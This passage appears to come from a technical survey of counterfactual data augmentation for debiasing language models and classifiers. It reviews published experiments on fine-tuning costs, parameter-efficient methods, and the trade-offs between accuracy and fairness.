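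Zayed and colleagues compute the score after one pass through the training data and average it over five runs. With BERT, an insult containing "king" scored 0.36 when "king" was swapped for "queen", while "women drivers are terrible" scored only 0.10. The ranking is fairly stable, according to the appendix of *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*. A single run and the average share more than 60% of their texts when selecting the top 10%, and more than 80% when selecting the top 30% or more.

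They then keep a random 30 to 50% of the originals and the highest-scoring 0 to 50% of the counterfactuals. This drops at least half of the augmented dataset. Much of the dropped data is redundant, since many texts don't mention gender. Their Twitter dataset, for instance, has 16,907 tweets but only 1,617 gendered pronouns. When a tweet has no gendered words or names, ordinary augmentation adds an identical copy.

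On all three of their datasets, with both BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), training on the pruned data gave fairer classifiers than full augmentation or substitution. One of their three measures was demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier flags a set of test sentences before and after a gender swap. AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, fell by no more than 3%. They imposed this limit when choosing the settings, so it does not show that pruning generally has little effect on AUC. When they kept all the originals and added counterfactuals in order of GE score, fairness improved faster than with other rankings, but AUC often fell.

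The gains are also small in absolute terms, because demographic parity, where 1 is perfect, was already around 0.96 or higher without any treatment. The comparison favours pruning, because Zayed and colleagues picked the best of 18 combinations of percentages for their method, while full augmentation has only one setting. Choosing both sets at random, with the same freedom to pick percentages, also did fairly well. The clearest evidence for the score is that reversing it, which keeps the counterfactuals that changed the classifier's output least, gave the worst fairness of all the rankings.

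GE pruning and entropy filtering can give opposite results for the same sentence. If "He is a nurse" is unexpected for a biased model, its GE score is likely to be high and pruning will keep it, but its rewrites may also be uncertain enough for the entropy filter to drop them. The GE score also doesn't measure the quality of the swap. "His Spinster of Science" could change a classifier's output just because it is strange, and would then rank among the counterfactuals most worth keeping.

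## Fine-tuning a language model on swapped text: what the swaps cost and what fine-tuning costs

Developers usually fine-tune an existing model on the counterfactuals, since training a new one from scratch costs far more. Fine-tuning on any text changes a model, so if its English gets worse after training on counterfactuals, the cause may be the swaps or the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same text without swaps separates these two effects, but many studies leave this copy out. In the three experiments below that include it, fine-tuning itself caused most of the decline, where there was any.

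### How a small corpus overwrites earlier learning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss on the new corpus alone, so the model is not penalised for getting worse at text the corpus lacks. Each weight contributes to many predictions, so a change that improves predictions for one sentence can worsen predictions for others. Researchers call the resulting decline catastrophic forgetting.

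Some shift in word statistics is the whole purpose of the exercise, but it should be cheap. Suppose that in ordinary text "the nurse said" leads to "she" 70% of the time, to "he" 10% and to something else 20%, and that a model trained on counterfactuals predicts 40%, 40% and 20%. (The figures are invented.) On ordinary text, the extra loss at this position is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.25$$

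If one token in twenty were at such a position, the average loss would rise by about 0.013 and perplexity by about 1.3%. In one experiment described below, GPT-2's perplexity nearly tripled, and a rise that large has to come from other things the model learned or lost, such as topics, sentence lengths and style. Parihar and colleagues attribute the damage to altered word sequences, but any small corpus has its own word sequences, even without swaps.

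Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured the effects of the swaps and of fine-tuning separately. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention professions, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained RoBERTa on the resulting 6.1 gigabytes for 100,000 steps. RoBERTa was originally trained on 160 gigabytes of text that already included Wikipedia. They repeated the training on the same sentences without swaps. They also tried freezing the whole model and training only new embeddings for 303 profession names, which adds 0.21% to the number of parameters. The table gives average scores on eight GLUE tasks.

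| Further training | All weights updated | Only the new embeddings updated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Original sentences | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Originals and counterfactuals | 80.2 | 83.3 |

When all weights were updated, fine-tuning alone lowered the score by 5.1 points, and the counterfactuals lowered it by another 1.2. With the model frozen, the drops were 1.4 and 1.8 points. Freezing therefore prevented most of the forgetting but did not reduce the loss from the swaps. When Fatemi and colleagues added the new embeddings but still updated every weight, the score was 80.4, so the protection comes from the freezing, not from the extra parameters.

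Two tasks with little training data, CoLA and RTE, account for over 80% of the drop in scores from the swaps in both columns, so that drop is less certain than the one from fine-tuning. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the swaps lowered the frozen model's score from 59.6 to 50.5. Grammatical errors in the counterfactuals could explain this, although Fatemi and colleagues found none in a sample of 500 sentences. They later found pronouns of the wrong gender next to rare nouns missing from the word list, such as "spinster".

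Shorter training would have avoided much of the loss. Fatemi and colleagues used accuracy on Winogender as a rough measure of fairness. In this test, a model must work out whether a pronoun refers to a person named by profession or to someone else. Untreated RoBERTa scored 50.9%, and the frozen version scored 64.3% after 20,000 steps and only 64.5% after 100,000. Between those two points, its GLUE score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. Stopping at 20,000 steps would have kept nearly all of the benefit and limited the GLUE loss to 0.6 points. In a smaller trial with BERT, updating every weight for 10,000 steps lowered the GLUE average by only 0.7. BERT's original training text was only about twice the size of the new corpus and also came largely from Wikipedia.

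### Training a few added parameters

Profession embeddings are one example of parameter-efficient tuning, in which the developer freezes the original weights $\theta_0$ and trains a small set of added parameters $\varphi$ on the augmented corpus $D_1$:

$$\min_{\varphi} L(\theta_0, \varphi; D_1)$$

The original weights don't change, so removing the added parts restores the original model, as *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) points out for one such method. While in place, the added parts can change the model's behaviour only in limited ways.

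Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, combined CDA with three methods of this kind:

- Prompt tuning puts trainable vectors in front of the text, as if they were extra words. Xie and Lukasiewicz used 16 of them, or 12,288 parameters.
- Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors inside every layer, where the model's attention mechanism can draw on them when it processes each word. With 16 per layer, this took 294,912 parameters.
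- Adapter tuning inserts a small network into every layer. It squeezes the representation $H$ of each word down to a few numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the original:

$$H \leftarrow H + f(HW_{\text{down}})W_{\text{up}}$$

In their adapters, $W_{\text{down}}$ reduced 768 numbers to 16, so the correction could move a representation in only 16 learned directions. The adapters had 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of the 110 million in BERT or the 124 million in GPT-2.

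They trained every version for two passes over a sample of counterfactually augmented Wikipedia. The scores below are averages over five runs. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, using the pseudo-perplexity described earlier for BERT.

| Model | Training | StereoSet SS | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 5.2 | 84.2 |
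| BERT | All weights | 56.4 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 84.2 |
| BERT | Prefix | 57.8 | 53.6 | 4.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT | Prompt | 58.1 | 57.6 | 4.6 | 84.7 |
| BERT | Adapter | 56.0 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-2 | None | 62.7 | 56.9 | 29.7 | 91.0 |
| GPT-2 | All weights | 61.9 | 55.9 | 81.8 | 90.2 |
| GPT-2 | Prefix | 61.4 | 54.7 | 31.4 | 91.2 |
| GPT-2 | Prompt | 61.3 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-2 | Adapter | 60.3 | 52.3 | 35.3 | 90.9 |

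For GPT-2, updating all the weights was worse than the lighter methods on every measure. It raised perplexity from 29.7 to 81.8 and reduced bias least. Adapters reduced bias most in both models, though GPT-2's stereotype score still moved only 2.3 of the 12.7 points needed for balance. BERT's perplexity fell below its original value with all three lighter methods, probably because both the training text and the test text come from Wikipedia.

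GPT-2's LMS hardly changed while its perplexity nearly tripled, so even a badly damaged model can keep a high LMS. In Parihar and colleagues' experiment, BERT's LMS fell by 11.5 points with plain CDA, which therefore indicates severe damage. Their bias scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes over the data, and they did not train a copy of the model on unswapped text for comparison.

Xie and Lukasiewicz didn't train one either, but they did vary the text while keeping the swaps. Their main corpus consisted of separate sentences averaging about 107 tokens, but they measured GPT-2's perplexity on passages of 992 tokens. In a follow-up with one run per corpus, they also trained on Wikipedia passages of 1,024 tokens and on similar passages from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's original training data. Each cell below gives perplexity, then the stereotype score.

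| Training text, with swaps | All weights | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, single sentences | 80.5 / 61.3 | 34.9 / 60.5 |
| Wikipedia, long passages | 56.5 / 61.7 | 34.5 / 62.3 |
| OpenWebText, long passages | 38.3 / 62.4 | 33.1 / 61.9 |

Fine-tuning on longer passages from a more familiar source removed over four fifths of the rise in perplexity, although the texts still contained swaps. Fine-tuning only on short sentences had apparently reduced GPT-2's ability to handle long text. The choice of text affected the adapter model much less.

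The corpora that harmed the model less also removed less bias. With long Wikipedia passages, the adapter model's CrowS-Pairs score rose from the untreated model's 56.9 to 59.9. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that a swapped word late in a long passage has little influence because the loss is averaged over all tokens in the passage.

Methods that train only a small set of added parameters did less well on their test of factual recall, which checks whether the right completion of a factual statement is among a model's ten best guesses. On the Google-RE dataset, BERT's success rate fell from 28.7% to 21.4% after full fine-tuning, and to between 22.0% and 23.2% with the lighter methods. On T-REx, it fell from 56.9% to 53.7% after full fine-tuning and further, to 51.7%, with adapters. GPT-2 mostly kept or improved its recall, which Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute to the facts in Wikipedia. These are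 single runs, but they suggest that freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that it can still recall what it could before. The facts may still be in the frozen weights while the adapter interferes with retrieving them.

### Checking grammar and context before swapping

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge and colleagues tested whether better counterfactuals produce a less biased model, which would make the drawbacks of fine-tuning easier to accept. They used Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens from news, web pages and Wikipedia. It contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words, so 72% of its gendered words were male.

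They measured imbalance with the demographic representation score (DR). For $M$ groups, where $s_i$ is group $i$'s share of the counted words,

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|s_i - \frac{1}{M}\right|$$

Zero means equal shares. With two genders the maximum is 0.5, and Small Heap scored 0.216.

Their plain method swaps words from a list and uses a part-of-speech tagger for the two senses of "her". It works in one direction only, turning male words into female ones in a random half of the sentences that contain them. Each counterfactual replaces its original. Their improved method, grammar- and context-aware CDA (GC-CDA), adds four controls:

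1. It skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical keyword, such as "president" or "war", because swapping these could falsify facts.
2. It calculates how many sentences need to change to balance the groups, instead of flipping a coin for each.
3. A language model picks the most natural replacement from the word list in 80% of cases. The other 20% are random picks, for variety.
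4. A language model compares the result with the original and rejects it if it is ungrammatical or factually wrong.

They applied both methods to gender, age and religion. One person then judged 100 sentences. The share of correct decisions includes both good counterfactuals and sentences the method rightly left unchanged.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | DR (original) | Correct decisions |
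|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 (38%) | 0.121 (0.216) | 40% |
| Gender | GC-CDA | 80,000 (16%) | 0.080 (0.216) | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 (34%) | 0.054 (0.355) | 23% |
| Age | GC-CDA | 1,300 (2%) | 0.334 (0.355) | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 (30%) | 0.217 (0.409) | 6% |
| Religion | GC-CDA | 1,200 (6%) | 0.378 (0.409) | 46% |

For gender, GC-CDA did better on both counts. The rise from 40% to 77% is too large to be due to sampling chance, though a second judge might have applied different standards. The 77% includes sentences left unchanged, so it isn't the share of finished counterfactuals that were good.

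The better balance comes mostly from calculating how many sentences to change. DR does not show which group is larger, but the published counts imply that plain swapping left more female words than male ones. It changed 189,667 sentences, each with at least one male word, so at most 402,576 of the 827,704 gendered words could still be male. The DR score of 0.121 therefore means that about 62% were female. Swapping about 30% of the male words instead of half would have balanced the corpus almost exactly, without a language model.

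The checks rejected nearly all the swaps for age and religion, and the imbalance fell by only 6% for age and 7% for religion. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use gendered words constantly, even where gender is irrelevant, as in "The engineer said she would review the code", but seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the sentence. Swapping an age or religion term is therefore likely to leave the rest of the sentence making no sense.

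For religion, even GC-CDA's decisions about whether and how to swap were wrong more often than right. The language model's instructions may be partly to blame, since one of their worked examples changes a Buddhist monk to a "Jewish monk". Training on poor religious swaps could also do harm. When Xie and Lukasiewicz used prompt tuning against religious bias in BERT, its CrowS-Pairs score for religion went from 62.9 to 83.1, further from balance. They suspect the cause was their religious word lists, which were shorter than the gender list and had more ambiguous words.

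Checking one sentence at a time also misses false statements about real people. Small Heap includes a news sentence about a billionaire investor who says he has the backing for a ballot measure to split California into six states. Both methods changed the investor to a woman. The sentence contains no name, so the language model had little basis for flagging the change.

### The same models with and without swaps

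Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models that were much newer than BERT: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained copies on the plain swaps, on the GC-CDA text, and on a similar amount of gendered text from Small Heap without swaps. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, in this case 16 numbers wide, so they contain far fewer parameters than $W$.

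HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Untreated | Original text | Plain swaps | GC-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.477 | 0.445 | 0.443 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.546 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points on HellaSwag after training on unswapped text, and slightly less after training on either kind of swapped text. For the 1B model, the swaps changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Comparing only the untreated model with one trained on swapped text would have made the swaps look responsible for a loss that occurs without them. GC-CDA's better grammar made no clear difference to the scores. HellaSwag is a coarse test, though, and could miss small errors in pronouns or agreement.

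The results also show that parameter-efficient tuning does not always prevent forgetting. Görge and colleagues made ten passes over a corpus of about 19 million tokens, and ten passes may have been too many.

Training was much less harmful in an earlier experiment with the same kind of control. In *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023) used LoRA to train a medium-sized GPT-2 on 3.6 million sentences from unpublished novels, with and without counterfactuals. Perplexity was 17.8 without counterfactuals and 18.0 with them, a difference of about 1% that the intended change in pronouns could explain by itself. The LMS was 91.7 before training, 91.8 after training on the original text and 91.9 after training with counterfactuals.

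The comparison with unswapped text matters just as much for bias. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four tests:

| Test (ideal score) | Untreated | Original text | Plain swaps | GC-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

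RedditBias tests whether a model assigns a lower probability to comments about one group than to the same comments about another. BBQ measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence with something hurtful.

Both swapped versions show less bias than the untreated model on all four tests, but this is not clear evidence that the swaps work, because the copy trained on unswapped text shows even less bias on three of them. On HONEST, the three fine-tuned copies barely differ. Results for the smaller models are mixed. With Llama 3.2 1B, the swapped versions beat the unswapped one on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ but not on the other two tests. With Qwen, training on plain swaps left more bias than training on unswapped text on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ.

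Görge and colleagues trained each version once, with a fixed random seed. When Xie and Lukasiewicz repeated full fine-tuning five times, CrowS-Pairs scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for GPT-2 and 2.2 for BERT, so gaps of two or three points in the table may be due to chance. Görge and colleagues also removed 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences from the swapped versions, so the swaps are not the only difference between the texts.

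Bias scores can also fall in other settings without any attempt at debiasing. *GRADIEND* (2025) reports that training on an ordinary pronoun-resolution task generally lowered measured bias, though not in DistilBERT or GPT-2. One possible reason is that a model that has become worse at language gives more random answers, which look balanced. Llama 3.1 8B got worse at HellaSwag, but these experiments don't establish that this caused its lower bias scores.

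Fine-tuning can itself increase bias, and when it does, comparing CDA only with the untreated model understates how much the swaps help. Matzken and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 preferred sentences such as "This man is a carpenter" to the same sentence about a woman. The untreated model preferred the male version 43.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% after training on unswapped novels and 55.1% after training with counterfactuals. The CDA score was only 1.2 points closer to 50% than the untreated model's, but 4 points closer than that of the model trained on unswapped novels. StereoSet scores hardly differed, at 66.2 for the untreated model, 66.5 after unswapped training and 66.2 with counterfactuals.

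### Overcorrection on occupation prompts

The swaps had a much clearer effect when Görge and colleagues asked their models to complete sentences such as "The nurse is a". They used ten jobs stereotyped as female and ten stereotyped as male, with 100 completions for each. The table converts their directional DR scores into the percentage of gendered words that were female, first for the female-stereotyped jobs and then for the male-stereotyped ones.

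| Model | Untreated | Original text | Plain swaps | GC-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78 / 36 | 85 / 29 | 98 / 85 | 95 / 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73 / 25 | 72 / 19 | 88 / 59 | 87 / 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 / 21 | 60 / 20 | 85 / 64 | 74 / 47 |

With GC-CDA, both Llama models were close to balance on male-stereotyped jobs such as engineer and mechanic. Training on unswapped text left these jobs mostly male, so the change comes from the altered data. But on jobs such as nurse and secretary, every model trained on swapped text was more stereotyped than the untreated model.

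Swapping in one direction would produce this pattern. Suppose an invented corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he", and 100 about engineers, 20 with "she" and 80 with "he". Changing half of the "he" sentences to "she" raises the number of "she" sentences to 60 for engineers, but also to 95 for nurses. This removes half of the sentences about male nurses, which were the best evidence against the stereotype. Plain swapping also made women the majority in the corpus as a whole, which may be why it overcorrected more than GC-CDA in all three models.

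After training, the models treated the two groups of jobs more alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the groups was 50 percentage points before training, 40 after training on the original text, 21 with plain swaps and 27 with GC-CDA. The gap also narrowed in the other two models, although Qwen's gap had to shrink once one of its figures approached 100%. An average over all twenty jobs would hide this improvement and mainly show the shift towards women.

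Webster and colleagues had seen similar overcorrection when they trained models on counterfactuals alone. Swapping in both directions should avoid it, because some female nurses would then become male. Görge and colleagues left out the originals because keeping them would enlarge the training data, but substitution in both directions would not have enlarged it.

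## When debiasing lowers task accuracy and when it raises it

Most developers care more about accuracy on their own task, such as sorting biographies or spotting toxic comments, than about tests of general ability such as HellaSwag. Counterfactual augmentation lowers task accuracy in some experiments and raises it in others. Much of this difference comes from the test data. A classifier that stops using gender makes more mistakes on a test with the same gender skew as the training set, but it can make fewer on a test where gender is unrelated to the correct answer.

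### Two classifiers on two test sets

Guessing from gender alone whether a person's job is female-dominated or male-dominated is right 79.7% of the time on data with the same gender mix as Tokpo and Calders's 2023 biographies. Accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced test, where each group of jobs has as many women as men.

Real classifiers also use the rest of the biography. Suppose that 80% of biographies describe the work so clearly that any classifier gets them right, while the other 20% are vague and point to the right group only 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) For the vague biographies, gender predicts the group better than the text does in the training data, so training favours a classifier that relies on gender. The table compares this classifier with one that ignores gender.

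| Classifier | Test with the training mix | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Follows gender when the text is vague | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| Ignores gender | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Removing the shortcut lowers accuracy by 3.9 points on the first test and raises it by 2.0 on the second, although the classifiers are the same in both columns.

The result for any other mix follows from a short formula. Let $s$ be the share of test cases in which the person's gender fits the skew, such as women in female-dominated jobs. If debiasing lowers accuracy by $L$ on those cases and raises it by $G$ on the rest, overall accuracy changes by

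$$(1-s)\,G - s\,L$$

In the example, $L$ is 8 points and $G$ is 12, so debiasing raises accuracy whenever fewer than 60% of the test cases fit the skew.

Which test is more informative depends on where the developer will use the classifier. If its users have the same gender mix as the training data, the classifier will make more mistakes in total, as it did on the first test, even though it treats men and women more equally. But the skew in these biographies was artificial, so a test with that mix would not represent any real population. A balanced test gives male nurses as much weight as female ones, so it better shows whether the classifier has learned to recognise the work.

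### FairFlow's accuracy on balanced tests

Tokpo and Calders used balanced test sets for FairFlow in 2024, and said beforehand that they therefore expected fairer models to score higher. The tests had about 4,000 biographies, 1,000 comments and 1,000 court cases. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Training data | Biographies | Comments | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 91.20 | 88.50 | 97.60 |
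| With word swaps | 92.53 | 90.25 | 97.83 |
| With output of the generator trained on unrepaired swaps | 92.64 | 90.62 | 97.36 |
| With FairFlowV1 | 92.97 | 90.75 | 98.08 |
| With FairFlowV2 | 92.81 | 90.00 | 98.32 |

Every kind of augmentation raised accuracy on the biographies and comments, where the training data was strongly skewed. FairFlowV1 raised accuracy on the biographies by 1.8 points, or about 70 more correct answers. Plain word swaps account for three quarters of that gain, so the repair and the generator contributed little to accuracy.

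We can use the published gaps between men and women to estimate how the classifier would have done on a skewed test. If the gaps run in the direction of the training skew, as one would expect, then in a test with four groups of equal size (men and women in each class), the average of the TPRD and FPRD equals the difference in accuracy between people who fit the skew and people who go against it. For biographies without augmentation, the gaps were 0.133 and 0.151, which average 0.142. Since overall accuracy was 91.2%, the classifier must have been right about 98.3% of the time for people who fit the skew and 84.1% for the others.

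| Accuracy (%) | Biographies, original | Biographies, FairFlowV1 | Comments, original | Comments, FairFlowV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender fits the skew | 98.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| Gender goes against the skew | 84.1 | 90.2 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Balanced test (published) | 91.2 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| Test where 80% fit the skew | 95.5 | 94.6 | 92.7 | 91.8 |

On these estimates, FairFlowV1 would have lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on both datasets if 80% of the test cases had fitted the skew. The two classifiers would have been equally accurate if about 70% had fitted it. FairFlow's published gains are therefore good evidence that the classifiers relied less on gender, but they don't show that debiasing preserves accuracy in general.

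The extra training data could also explain part of the gains. The court cases are a rough check because the classifier trained on them had no measured gender gap to remove. Accuracy still rose by 0.5 points with FairFlowV1 and 0.7 with FairFlowV2, but fell by 0.2 with the unrepaired generator. Each change amounts to seven cases or fewer, so chance could explain them all.

The same results include F1 scores that cannot be right under the usual definition. For the original biographies, F1 is 47.92 and accuracy is 91.20%, but with two classes of equal size, F1 must be between about 90 and 92 at that accuracy. The other F1 scores for biographies and comments are between 48 and 50, and those for the court cases are about 53. Tokpo and Calders do not explain the discrepancy, so the accuracies are the safer figures to use.

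### FairBERTa and the fairscore

Qian and colleagues examined the opposite case by testing on the original, unbalanced data. They applied their perturber, the BART model trained on human rewrites, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The changes covered race and age as well as gender.

For pretraining, they ran the perturber over RoBERTa's 160-gigabyte training corpus. In each stretch of 256 tokens, it changed one person's gender, race or age. The edited text replaced the original, so the corpus stayed the same size. They then trained a model with RoBERTa's architecture on the edited corpus and called it FairBERTa. They also trained a RoBERTa and a FairBERTa on a smaller corpus, 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia.

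After ordinary fine-tuning on six GLUE tasks, FairBERTa scored slightly higher on average than RoBERTa, with 84.65 against 84.29 for the large corpus and 83.32 against 83.26 for the small one. With the small corpus, FairBERTa gained 3.0 points on CoLA, the grammar task, but lost 1.3 on film-review sentiment and 1.5 on sentence similarity. The large-corpus comparison used the RoBERTa released by its original developers, so small differences could come from how the two teams trained their models.

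For fine-tuning, Qian and colleagues ran the perturber over the task's training examples and kept the labels, a method they call fairtuning. Fairtuning replaces the original texts with the perturbed ones, whereas FairFlow adds its new texts to the originals.

To measure fairness they introduced the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's answers that change when the perturber rewrites the test examples. For a classifier $f$ and a test set $X$, with $\tilde{x}$ as the rewritten version of $x$,

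$$\mathrm{fairscore} = 100 \times \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}$$

The fairscore is the percentage of examples mentioning a person's gender, race or age on which a classifier changes its answer after the perturber rewrites the text. Lower is better, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would score zero, so the fairscore means little without the accuracy. The fairscore also measures consistency under the perturber's own rewrites, which fairtuned models have already seen in training.

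The next table shows the average effect of fairtuning on four models: the two versions of RoBERTa and the two of FairBERTa. Each model's scores are medians of five runs. Task scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, which are scored by correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Share of examples rewritten | Change in task score | Fairscore before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 47% | −1.5 | 5.0 → 6.6 |
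| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 46% | −1.4 | 6.2 → 4.5 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 37% | −0.9 | – |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 31% | −0.1 | 2.2 → 1.7 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 23% | −0.1 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 21% | −0.1 | 6.4 → 3.2 |

Fairtuning lowers accuracy slightly but consistently, although Qian and colleagues conclude that it does not degrade accuracy. The score fell in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and task, rose in three and stayed the same in three. All four averages fell, by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the largest single loss was 2.7 points on RTE. The tasks with the most rewritten examples lost the most, which suggests that the rewrites caused the losses.

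Fairtuning did not always trade accuracy for lower bias. On QQP, it halved the fairscore with almost no loss of accuracy. On RTE, it lowered accuracy the most and improved none of the four models' fairscores. But RTE is a small dataset, and Qian and colleagues saw more variation between runs on it than on the other tasks.

Changing the pretraining text gave a better trade-off between debiasing and accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning, FairBERTa had a lower average fairscore than RoBERTa (3.57 against 4.66 with the large corpus, and 4.25 against 4.75 with the small one), and average accuracy did not fall. But this requires pretraining a model from scratch, which took about three days on 256 GPUs even for a model of this size.

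### Stronger changes to the text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, tried three strengths of intervention on the same task. Their method turns a biography into an embedding, changes the gender information in it, and uses a second model to turn the result back into text, rather than swapping words directly. The mildest version erases gender from the embedding. The next shifts the embeddings of one gender so that their average and spread match those of the other, and the strongest pushes them further in the same direction.

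They added the new texts to the original biographies and trained a classifier to choose among all 28 professions. The gap is again the root mean square difference in true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42% | 14.27 |
| Originals with pronouns and other gender markers removed | 85.33% | 11.22 |
| Originals plus texts with gender erased | 86.59% | 12.95 |
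| Originals plus texts moved to the other gender | 86.12% | 12.13 |
| Originals plus texts pushed further | 85.76% | 10.59 |

Among the three kinds of augmentation, accuracy falls as the gap narrows. Avitan and colleagues do not describe rebalancing the test data, so this drop is expected if the classifier stops using a clue that still helps there. The loss was small, as the strongest version removed about a quarter of the gap and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. It was also fairer and more accurate than deleting the gender markers. F1 rose with all three kinds of augmentation, from 79.6 to between 80.3 and 81.8, so whether performance improved or declined depends on the measure.

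### Gains that may have other causes

Accuracy can rise after augmentation for reasons that have little to do with gender. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025), the counterfactuals changed nationality, religion, sexuality and other group terms as well as gender. Bauer and colleagues started with 2,649 Dutch posts that mentioned at least one of 85 such terms. They used four methods, two of which relied on a large language model, and generated between 15,175 and 49,104 counterfactuals with each. They then fine-tuned a Dutch version of BERT on the counterfactuals.

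Accuracy rose from 75% to between 77% and 79%. Most of the gain came from harmless posts. The original classifier recognised only 72% of them, often labelling the rest as offensive, while those trained on augmented data recognised 81% to 84%. However, the share of offensive posts recognised fell from 91% to 80% or 81%. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that more training data may explain part of the improvement.

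They suggest that counterfactuals from the large language model may have added noise, because the two classifiers trained on them have F1 scores of 0.61, against 0.79 for the other two methods. The comparison appears to mix two kinds of average. The 0.61 matches a plain average over the four classes of post, which gives rare classes equal weight, but the 0.79 does not. All five classifiers, including the original, have an F1 between 0.61 and 0.63 when it is calculated as a plain average of the published scores for each class. By that measure, none of the four methods clearly helped or harmed performance.

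The fairness results are also less favourable for gender than for the groups as a whole. Bauer and colleagues inserted different group terms into short templates such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]" and measured how much the predicted label changed. Augmentation reduced the average change across all groups from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16. For gender terms, it reduced the change from 0.07 to zero on harmless templates but raised it from 0.10 to between 0.21 and 0.25 on toxic ones. The average across both template types rose from 0.085 to between 0.105 and 0.125, so the classifiers became slightly less consistent about gender.

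*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains, but its method adds texts whose label differs from that of the original. It uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to break a text into short statements, change the ones that determine the label, swap gendered words, and write a new text from the result. For example, a positive film review becomes a negative one about people of another gender. With BERT, accuracy on IMDB film reviews rose from 91.5% to 95.4%, and accuracy on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 82.4% to 91.1%.

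The gender swap does not seem to be responsible for these gains. Jin and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on the film reviews:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither gender swap nor shuffling | 94.9% |
| Gender swap only | 92.9% |
| Shuffling the statements only | 95.7% |
| Both | 95.4% |

The swap lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on its own and by 0.3 points when the method also shuffled the statements. Jin and colleagues measured gender bias in a different model, a BERT further trained on the reviews but not to classify them. Its stereotype score was 51.4, compared with 58.6 for a BERT trained the same way without the added texts. These scores do not measure bias in the more accurate classifiers.

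### Swaps that make the label false

Debiasing is expected to lower a classifier's accuracy when it removes a shortcut the classifier relied on. Accuracy can also fall, even on a balanced test set, if the classifier learns incorrect patterns from the counterfactuals.

Augmentation keeps each example's original label, which becomes wrong if the swap changes the right answer. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the first sentence is "John saw his aunt", the second is "John saw his uncle", and the second is labeled as not following from the first. If the perturber changes "aunt" to "uncle", the sentences become identical, so the second does follow. A classifier trained on this pair with the old label learns that a sentence does not follow from an identical one.

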